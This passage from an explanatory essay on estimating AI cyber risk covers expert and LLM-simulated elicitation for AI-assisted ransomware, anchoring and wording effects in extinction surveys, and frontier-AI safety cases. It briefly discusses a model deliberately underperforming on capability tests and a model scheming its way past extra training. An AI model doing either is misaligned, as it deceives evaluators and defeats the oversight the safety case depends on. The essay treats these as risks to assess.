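| Number of gangs | 5 | 18 | 64 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 72 | 250 | 712 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 1.3% | 4.4% | 17.6% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Total damage per year | $30 million | $196 million | $2,910 million | 14.9 | 6.5 |

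On the first check, the interval for the chance of getting into the network is much longer on the lower side, the one for the number of gangs is almost symmetric, and the one for total damage is longer on the upper side. The comparison is approximate because it uses most likely values instead of medians. If the median total damage were about $300 million, its interval would be symmetric on a ratio scale.

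For the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' total ranged from $8.8 million to $1,749 million, so the upper end was 199 times the lower end. For the more capable AI, the range was wider in dollars, but the upper end was only 96 times the lower end. Whether these experts became less certain as AI improved therefore depends on whether we measure the range in dollars or as a ratio.

### Language models in place of experts

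The human study required weeks or months of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. SaferAI therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional backgrounds and asked it the same kind of questions.

On the small-business model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did and were less uncertain, especially about highly capable AI. The prompt in the methodology paper tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past, but this evidently wasn't enough to make its ranges as wide as the human ones.

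For two of the eight models that relied entirely on simulated experts, expected damage was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead a skilled attacker and slow the work down, but Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts had often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a much narrower and more even one. Suppose the original estimate is 100, with a range of 50 to 400, and the simulated expert raises it to 105, with a range of 80 to 130. The best guess rises by 5%, but the mean falls by 26%, from 142 to 105. The apparent benefit of AI in those two models may come largely from narrower ranges that left out the downside tail.

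Lorenz and Fritz repeated the small-business study with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, each playing a panel of five experts. They again matched the human experts well on probabilities. The table gives the median estimates of quantities for the most capable AI, after discussion:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
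| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and about 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Simulated experts are therefore not always more conservative than human ones. Both language models' written reasons included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, so those reasons don't explain why one model's estimate of the number of gangs was more than six times the other's.

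The human panel is also an imperfect benchmark. In an earlier SaferAI study of malware development, two human panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's.

Lorenz and Fritz hid the success rates of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks and had five language models estimate them from the other systems' results. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. But the ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models weren't asked for ranges with a stated confidence level, so these percentages don't show that they missed a target such as 90%. The result still suggests that a language model's central estimates can be good when its tails are not. The published figures don't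 show how often the true value fell above the range and how often below, which the second check would need.

Discussion made the simulated panels' estimates look more certain than was justified. Simulated experts running on the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average before discussion and by 0.5 points afterwards. Differences between language models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Human experts also converged, but less, with a measure of the spread within their panel falling by about a quarter.

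In one case, discussion led a simulated expert to abandon its correct reading of a question about the ransoms that companies actually pay. According to the instructions, 30% of companies pay, and those that do pay $550,000 on average. Most of the experts mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. One Opus expert read the question correctly and estimated $575,000. After seeing the others' answers, it cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side".

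A panel that treats unusual answers as errors will tend to lose its tails. This panel lost a high estimate, but it could also have lost a low one. Rerunning the study costs only about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, so an assessor could use several language models and report how far apart their estimates are.

### Whether the numbers feign knowledge

A more basic objection is that nobody knows enough to give such estimates. No one has seen what ransomware gangs would do with an AI system that solves every BountyBench task, and fitting a distribution to a guess may only make it look like a measurement. Lohn (2026) makes this objection to single probabilities of an AI catastrophe in the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He argues that these probabilities mix randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part.

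Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to 1: how certain the expert is that the event will happen, how certain that it won't, and how much the expert doesn't know. As with the die, Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first number plus ignorance. A single probability comes from dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, and it can hide very different states of knowledge:

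| Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

In the lower row, the probability rests on almost no evidence. Moving just 0.001 from "won't" to "will" would double it to 0.5.

This method treats the two tails evenly, because evidence is collected separately for each side, but it is less helpful for making a decision. A developer who should add safeguards once the chance of danger reaches 10% can't tell whether to add them from a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A developer would nearly always act if guided by Plausibility alone and almost never if guided by Belief alone. The three numbers may be most useful for showing when more evidence is worth gathering.

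Combining experts' estimates is also harder. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If each assigns the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule. He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that experts have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities.

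Lohn also says that probabilities often suit cyber intrusions, because intrusions are common enough to collect statistics on. His objection is therefore weak against SaferAI's figures for attacks without AI, though many of those figures still depend on patchy data. It is much stronger against the estimates for AI that nobody had yet built.

SaferAI's modellers reply that specific numbers are easier to dispute. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the error is visible, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. They also argue that narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. In one test, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. For example, they had raised the chance that a gang could run its software from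 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The test had only one reviewer, and he knew that some of the values might be false.

The reply is more convincing about individual steps than about the total. Experts could agree on every narrow question and still reject the final figure because the model omits something they consider important, such as better defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an expert answering a broad question may consider possibilities that a detailed model misses. A simple check would be to ask the same experts directly for the chance that yearly damage exceeds, for example, $1 billion, and compare their answers with the model's estimate. If the direct answers had a much longer tail, the model would probably be missing something.

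For now, the modellers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their testable prediction is that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang should carry out many more attacks that combine theft with encryption. The increase should be large enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. Even then, it would be hard to show that AI was the cause, because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

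## How the wording of a question moves a tail probability

A public survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides evidence of how much wording matters, because its organisers asked the same group about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. Each answer was a direct estimate of the probability of this extreme downside outcome. SaferAI's experts all answered the same four questions about each quantity, so their answers don't allow this comparison.

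### The same event in percentages and in odds

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates came largely from the UK and US, according to a post Williams co-wrote for the institute. They first gave their answers as percentages.

In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities, then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

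| Median estimate by 2100 | Tournament experts | Superforecasters | Public, in percentages | Public, in odds with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's first estimate of the probability of extinction is 750,000 times the second for extinction from any cause, and 600,000 times the second for extinction from AI. Estimates vary much less between surveys that differ in other ways. Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI among US respondents, about seven times the first estimate of 2% here.

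A change this large would alter almost any decision. Under the rule for acting on a small probability, a 5% probability justifies a precaution if the harm is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1 in 15 million, the harm has to be about 15 million times as bad. Extinction might still be that bad, but few other harms would be.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either change, or both, could explain the difference between the two medians. Respondents had also seen the question before, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

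Other evidence suggests that the response scale and comparison risks both matter. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), Persoskie and Downs report three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on scales such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". They found that the scale strongly affected the answers, even when people could see comparison risks. Showing comparison risks also reduced gross overestimates of rare events.

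The institute also varied the examples, and its research director, Ezra Karger, described the result in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list, so the examples determined at least those people's answers.

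Karger thought the respondents might be badly calibrated or only trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their belief never changed, and "5%" and "1 in 15 million" both meant "unlikely". He cited Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at maybe 15%. If people use numbers this way, neither median should be used in a cost calculation.

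The odds format may also lower answers because large denominators are hard to judge. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is larger. If odds sound more alarming than the equivalent percentage, someone expressing a tiny risk will choose a larger denominator to compensate.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of rare events, and another would answer in odds after seeing examples of common ones, such as a die landing on five. Two more groups would get the remaining combinations.

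### Starting from a number and adjusting too little

People's estimates are pulled toward a number they have already seen, an effect called *anchoring*. In an experiment from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. After each spin, they asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 for people who saw 10, and 45 for people who saw 65.

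Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring occurs because people start from the available number and adjust toward a more plausible one, but stop too soon. The effect itself is robust. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples and found large effects.

Unlike the wheel, which carried no information about Africa, the examples in the extinction survey carried some information about what very small probabilities mean, so moving an answer toward an example may be a mistake or an improvement. Karger asked his interviewer to estimate the chance that a person in the US dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure, he said, was around 1 in 50,000, so her estimate went from at least 20 times too low to 1.4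 times too low. This is one person answering one question, but it shows why we shouldn't assume that an example biases the answers.

### Why ranges come out too narrow

Tversky and Kahneman applied the same idea to intervals. An evaluator whose best guess is 4 hours may start there when she estimates the upper and lower bounds and adjust too little in both directions, which would make both tails too short.

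In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that the ranges people gave in answer to interval questions were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval that narrow contains the true value only about 49% of the time. That is close to the result for the professionals in Russo and Schoemaker's tests.

Soll and Klayman also found that the form of the question mattered a great deal. People did worst when asked for a single range, better when asked for the low and high ends separately, and better still when also asked for a middle value. The benefit of asking for a middle value is hard to reconcile with the anchoring explanation, because stating that value should make people anchor on it more. Separate questions may help by making people look for reasons the value could be low and then reasons it could be high.

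In 2005 Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen found that people gave ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level they were asked for. When people later judged their own "90%" intervals, they sometimes reported confidence of 50% or less. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% interval. If someone gives a 50% interval but labels it 90%, the chance of a value above the upper bound is 25% instead of 5%.

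The IDEA protocol's four questions fit both findings, though SaferAI's fitted ranges still depend on the experts judging their own confidence correctly.

### How an anchor near zero shortens the downside tail

A best guess in the middle of the range shortens both tails, while an anchor at the bottom mostly shortens the upper tail.

Suppose an evaluator is estimating how often a new model would succeed at a difficult sabotage task. Her evidence supports a median of 1% and a 90% interval of 0.1% to 10%. The form she is filling in lists the previous model's success rate as 0.1%. She starts from that figure and, on a logarithmic scale, moves only 70% of the way to each value her evidence supports.

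| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What her evidence supports | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 13% |
| Anchored on her own best guess of 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Anchored on the old result of 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the lower bound does not change and the upper bound falls by three quarters. If a success rate above 5% would be dangerous, and the developer adds safeguards once the chance of danger reaches 10%, it would add them based on the evidence but not based on the anchored estimate.

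The first of the four checks would not detect this, because the interval in the last row looks even. Its upper bound is five times the median, and the median is five times the lower bound. Someone would have to compare the interval with the evidence or with later outcomes to see what had gone wrong.

The 70% and the logarithmic scale are both assumptions. If she adjusted by subtraction instead, the upper bound would fall only to about 7%. A high anchor would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the error depends on which numbers people see before they answer.

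### Lists and thresholds in AI surveys

Experts on AI risk often see other people's estimates before giving their own. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. The others were 1 in 10, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. The experts' median for AI-caused extinction was 3%. One would expect this if they had anchored on the list, but also if they agreed with the people on it or had learned from them.

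The superforecasters had the same material and gave 0.38%, so the list didn't determine the answer, though it may still have limited the highest ones. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go beyond it. If so, the list shortened the downside tail even though most of its entries were high by the superforecasters' standards.

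A list of past estimates is evidence worth considering, but its strength depends on whether the estimates are independent. Four people who arrive at 5% after reading one another's work provide little more evidence than one person would. An organiser could measure the list's influence by collecting estimates before showing it, and by showing it to only a random half of the experts.

Round thresholds could have a similar effect. If a company has said that it will add safeguards once the chance of danger reaches 10%, an expert who knows this may start from 10% and adjust slightly up or down. Coarse answer scales can also keep people from giving small probabilities. In a 2015 public survey by Randle and Eckersley on threats to humanity, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", so someone who believed a risk was 1 in 10,000 had to overstate it a hundredfold.

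### A hundred points for five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted for a group of researchers linked to MIT. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, in three rounds between September and November 2025.

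For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms on a similar scale, such as global democratic collapse. The average probability they gave to catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks in a scenario where organisations and governments carried on as usual, and at least 5% for all 24 in a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations.

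An expert who knew nothing about a risk might give each level 20 points. Experiments on probability judgement have found that people lean toward an even split across whatever categories they are given, a tendency called partition dependence. If every expert thought catastrophe impossible but moved a quarter of the way toward an even split, the average would be 5%. It would also be 5% if a quarter of the experts split their points evenly and the rest gave catastrophe none.

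The highest figures are harder to explain this way. With no new mitigations, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. Moving a lower estimate toward 20% can't take it past 20%. Both confidence intervals include 20%, so the excess may be chance, but an even split would then have to account for nearly all of the answer. The format therefore explains the absence of very low figures much better than the presence of high ones. It probably lengthens the downside tail for the least likely catastrophes, which is the opposite of the effect in the example with the old test result.

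The averages also don't show how much the experts differ. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 45%, the mean is 5.4%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The statement that "experts" consider all 24 risks at least 5% likely to cause catastrophe therefore describes the panel's average, and most members may not hold that view.

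The boundaries between the levels also matter. The researchers originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing because some risks had already caused more than $10 billion in damage. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belonged to neither level. A million deaths and human extinction received the same label, so readers can't tell from the answers how the experts divided the probability between them.

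Saeri and colleagues were aware of some of these problems. They kept their description of the mitigations short because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored people's answers. They also warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line, and that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. But they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary for general readers, makes the same comparison without the warning about the scale. An estimate that depends this much on the question format shouldn't trigger a fixed threshold until it has been checked using another format.

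The later rounds added more anchors. The experts saw histograms of one another's answers, and the form already contained their own answers from the previous round. The histograms let experts learn from their colleagues and the pre-filled answers save time, but both make it easier to stay near an existing number. The study's data are public, so others could look for clusters at exactly 20 points and for convergence between rounds.

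Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th by severity in the study, but it came eighth when the researchers asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the experts made their picks from all the risks, including those outside their field.

A different check would be to ask experts for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe. An expert who gave 5% to every risk but 3% to the whole set would have contradicted herself, and would probably want to revise one of the answers. If each risk had a 5% chance and they were independent, the answer would be 71%. If they always occurred together, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 12% with mitigations. The researchers didn't ask this question, and they warn against inferring the answer from the separate estimates.

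Asking for percentiles, as the ice-sheet studies did, avoids fixed levels. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared percentile questions with fixed bins, using simulations and 1,147 participants in five surveys, and found that percentile questions identified skilled forecasters more reliably. This doesn't establish that percentile questions give better estimates of rare catastrophes, and people who answer them can still anchor.

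### Whether experts and language models are susceptible

The extinction estimates that changed so much came from members of the public. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the alternative question on superforecasters or experts, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI-risk experts since.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity below its announcement, argued that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The tournament offers some support for the second claim. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they gave very small numbers even when answering in percentages. Training can also help. Participants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament became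 better calibrated after training in how to use base rates (how often similar events have happened before). But the questions in such tournaments rarely concern probabilities as small as one in a million.

Someone replying to the staff member pointed out that even if asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of several hundred thousand, the difference would still transform any risk assessment. The size of the effect on experts is unknown, and the result for the public doesn't justify dividing experts' estimates by any particular number.

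Asking an expert the same question in several formats would show whether the answer was unstable, but not which version was right. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers the same figure in more than one form, such as "5%" and "five out of every 100 people". An assessor could similarly ask for a percentage first and odds later, then take any large discrepancy back to the expert. To find out which format gives more accurate answers, researchers need to ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats were producing more accurate answers, though from only a few hundred people so far. Even a clear result would not establish which format works best for extinction caused by AI, which has no base rate.

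Forecasting prompts often give language models an anchor on purpose. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tells a model to start from base rates, adjust for recent news, and consult human predictions from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compares many wordings, including one that asks the model to consider the historical frequency of similar events before the details. These instructions are sensible when similar events exist. To measure anchoring, a researcher would instead have to vary an uninformative number, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel.

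Lorenz and Fritz's simulated expert, which gave up its correct ransom estimate, may be an example of anchoring on a group. Simulated panels are cheap to run, so a researcher could ask the same questions in percentages and in odds, each with either a high or a low example, and compare the four versions in an afternoon. The results would apply only to those models, but an assessor would learn from them whether simulated experts need the same precautions as human ones.

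## A safety case that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers

In engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An AI developer can make one by arguing step by step that a model is too weak to do serious harm, instead of asking experts for a probability. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

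*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what a safety case might look like for hacking. It uses an *inability* argument, in which the developer claims that the model couldn't give attackers much help even without safeguards. This is the simplest kind of safety argument, and most developers at the time relied on it, often without stating it explicitly.

This argument no longer works for the strongest models. Goemans and colleagues suggested taking test tasks from Cybench, but by the end of 2025 the best models could solve most of those tasks. The argument may still work for weaker models. The problems with measuring confidence in it also affect any safety case built from a chain of claims, including Anthropic's.

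### The argument in six steps

The claim at the top is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In shortened form, the argument for it runs:

1. Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel. This is true by definition.
2. Novel attacks won't cause unacceptable harm, because the developer watches for them, will revise the safety case if any appear, and can withdraw the model quickly. *Evidence:* monitoring arrangements and written protocols for revision and emergencies.
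3. For conventional attacks, the developer has identified the dangerous uses that demand the least from the model. One is helping a technical person with no security training to attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. *Evidence:* research on threats and outside review.
4. Certain hacking exercises are a good stand-in for those uses, and the developer has set the pass mark correctly. *Evidence:* expert opinion and experiments with people at each skill level.
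5. The model scored no higher than an apprentice. *Evidence:* test results and a second review of them.
6. The testers drew out the model's full ability, and the model did not underperform on purpose. *Evidence:* extra training on similar tasks, audits, and a watch on what other people get out of similar models.

The third step assumes that a model which fails at the easiest dangerous uses is unlikely to be a serious concern in other uses. This is questionable, because a model could fail to turn a novice into an apprentice and still save a skilled attacker a lot of time. A test of skill alone would also miss much of the increase in the number of gangs and attempts that SaferAI's experts expected. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that future versions should cover the number and scale of attacks.

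The paper also lists eight *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For instance, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a government's hackers might have better training data than the testers. The paper proposes remedies for some defeaters, such as a pass mark low enough to allow a margin, and leaves others to whoever writes a real safety case.

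Each claim in the template is either true or false, with nothing in between. Goemans and colleagues suggested that somebody should try attaching probabilities.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, February 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed this method for critical systems in general in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

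An author using the method first builds the positive argument, in which the lower claims should logically guarantee the higher ones wherever possible. The author and outside critics then search for defeaters. Some directly contradict a claim. An example would be a report that a novice had already used the model to break into a power company. Others are reasons to doubt the quality of the evidence, or to doubt that the evidence supports the claim even if it is sound. An unresolved defeater leaves its claim, and every claim above it, "unsupported". Finally, the author lists any small doubts that remain, and someone must explicitly accept them.

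Evidence must also distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of this, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)]

Suppose a model fails a hacking test. A model that lacks the ability would fail 95% of the time, and one that has it would fail, say, 30% of the time because of poor elicitation. The measure is then 0.52, on a scale where 1 is the strongest support and 0 is none. If poor elicitation would hide the ability 80% of the time, the measure falls to 0.09, and the failed test is nearly worthless as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers here, but both approaches are even-handed because the assessor has to consider how likely the evidence would be if she were wrong.

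### Confidence in seven parts

Barrett and colleagues worked through a small piece of the second step with invented details. The developer must be able to take the model offline within seven days of a novel attack. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. Each of these three claims has two parts, some evidence and an assumption that the evidence applies to real conditions. The seventh part of the argument is the assumption that no time is lost between the stages.

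Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities of the parts. The *product* method multiplies them, which is correct if they are independent. The *sum of doubts* method adds up the chances that each part is false and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
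| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

To be 95% confident in this one small piece, the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each of its parts. A case with 30 parts would need about 99.8% in each. Barrett and colleagues made up confidences between 60% and 90% for illustration, and multiplying them gave 17%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

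There is no obvious way to justify a probability of 99.3% for a claim such as "the company will withdraw a profitable model within a day". Barrett and colleagues tested one source of probabilities, a panel of 50 simulated experts that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The panel gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of proving valid. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme its way past the extra training. If the eight were independent, the chance that none was valid would be about 1 in 3,700, though Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or weaken most of the defeaters. On 100 ordinary forecasting questions, the same kind of panel had given less extreme probabilities than human forecasters did, so it will seldom report 99.3%, however strong the evidence.

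They concluded, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the numbers are more useful for making comparisons than for measuring safety. In their example, answering the objection that novel attacks often go unnoticed for weeks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the objection that managers might ignore the shutdown protocol would raise it only to 20%. A team short of time could therefore work on detection first.

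### When the parts depend on one another

The seven parts are unlikely to be independent. The same staff and budget might support detection, revision and withdrawal, so a company that is good at one is probably good at the others. If each part has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true can range from 65%, if no two parts ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, but that method gives a valid lower bound without it.

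Shared causes therefore tend to make the product too pessimistic when every link in a chain must hold. They tend to make the estimate too optimistic when a developer offers alternative arguments for the same claim. Suppose one argument relies on automated hacking tests and another on a trial with human novices, and each has a 90% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. If both used the same poorly chosen prompts, that chance may be little better than 90%. Rasmussen's reactor study may have mishandled this common-cause problem.

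Alternative arguments are still the most promising way to raise overall confidence, because two independent arguments for the same claim, each giving 90% confidence, together give 99%. A second piece of evidence helps most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first piece. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since introduced a method that treats claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

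### Why doubt only counts against the system

A confidence of 70% is the chance that every part of the argument holds. The system may be safe even if one part fails. For example, detection might take two days instead of one but revision three instead of five, so the developer still meets the seven-day limit. If the system is safe in 80% of the cases where the argument fails, the overall chance that it is safe is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 94%. Neither the template nor the two formulas account for that 80%.

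All eight defeaters in the template are reasons why the model might be more dangerous than the developer argues. The template doesn't list reasons why it might be less dangerous, although some are easy to find. The main claim deliberately leaves out safeguards, which presumably stop some attackers. If the pass mark is low, a model can also be judged dangerous even though it would be little use in a real attack.

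The third of the four checks shows the same bias. Greater uncertainty can raise a low probability, but adding another uncertain claim to a safety case always lowers confidence, however low it already was. A thorough author who writes down twenty assumptions will therefore score worse than a careless one who makes the same twenty but writes down only seven. Bloomfield and Rushby let an assessor manually adjust the result upward to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective.

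It is also unclear how much credit a developer should get for answering a doubt. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether defeating a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes an existing measure that counts the doubts an author has resolved out of all those identified, so eight out of eight is better than five out of eight. This measure is easy to game. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and an author could pad the list with weak objections that are easy to answer.

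Defenders of the lopsided form usually argue that whoever claims a system is safe should have to prove it. The developer writes the positive argument, wants to release the model, and can include any reasons for thinking it safe. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sided case is acceptable because a prosecutor argues the other side. Defeaters correspond to the prosecutor's arguments. On this view, a safety case only has to show whether the evidence meets the required standard, and failing to meet it does not show that the model is dangerous.

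That argument supports using a safety case to test whether the developer has made its case, but does little to justify using the result as an estimate of risk. Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases are not meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, and want separate risk models to supply those figures. Without them, nobody can see the combined effect of the cautious assumptions. If an author ignores safeguards, assumes unusually skilled attackers and sets a low pass mark, and each choice overstates the risk threefold, the case overstates it 27-fold. A decision-maker who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the model narrowly failed or is very probably harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that excessive conservatism can lead to the rejection of good systems.

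Their suggestion that a separate team write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe, would partly remedy this. The defeaters of a countercase are reasons to think the system is safer than its critics believe, so those reasons would then be written down. The two documents would still be unequal, because one strong defeater of the original case is enough for the countercase to succeed. A simpler addition would be for the author to state, alongside the case, a best estimate of the risk and the chance that the top claim is true even if the argument for it fails.

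### How a small doubt swamps a strong claim

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's chance of causing a given harm is at most 0.1%. She can't say how her belief is spread below 0.1%, or how bad things would be if she were wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out the highest overall probability of failure that is compatible with a statement like hers. They put all of the 99% at the worst value she allows, 0.1%, and count the remaining 1% as certain harm:

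0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

For a claimed limit *y* and a doubt *x*, the bound is *x* + *y* − *xy*. It can never be lower than the doubt, so improving the claim barely helps:

| Claimed limit on the chance of harm | Confidence in the claim | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1.10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.20% |

The work grew out of a licensing decision in the early 1990s. The software that would shut down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and after reviewing the whole plant, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident of the stronger figure could treat the weaker one as certain. By the formula, treating the weaker figure as certain requires 99.91% confidence in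 the stronger one.

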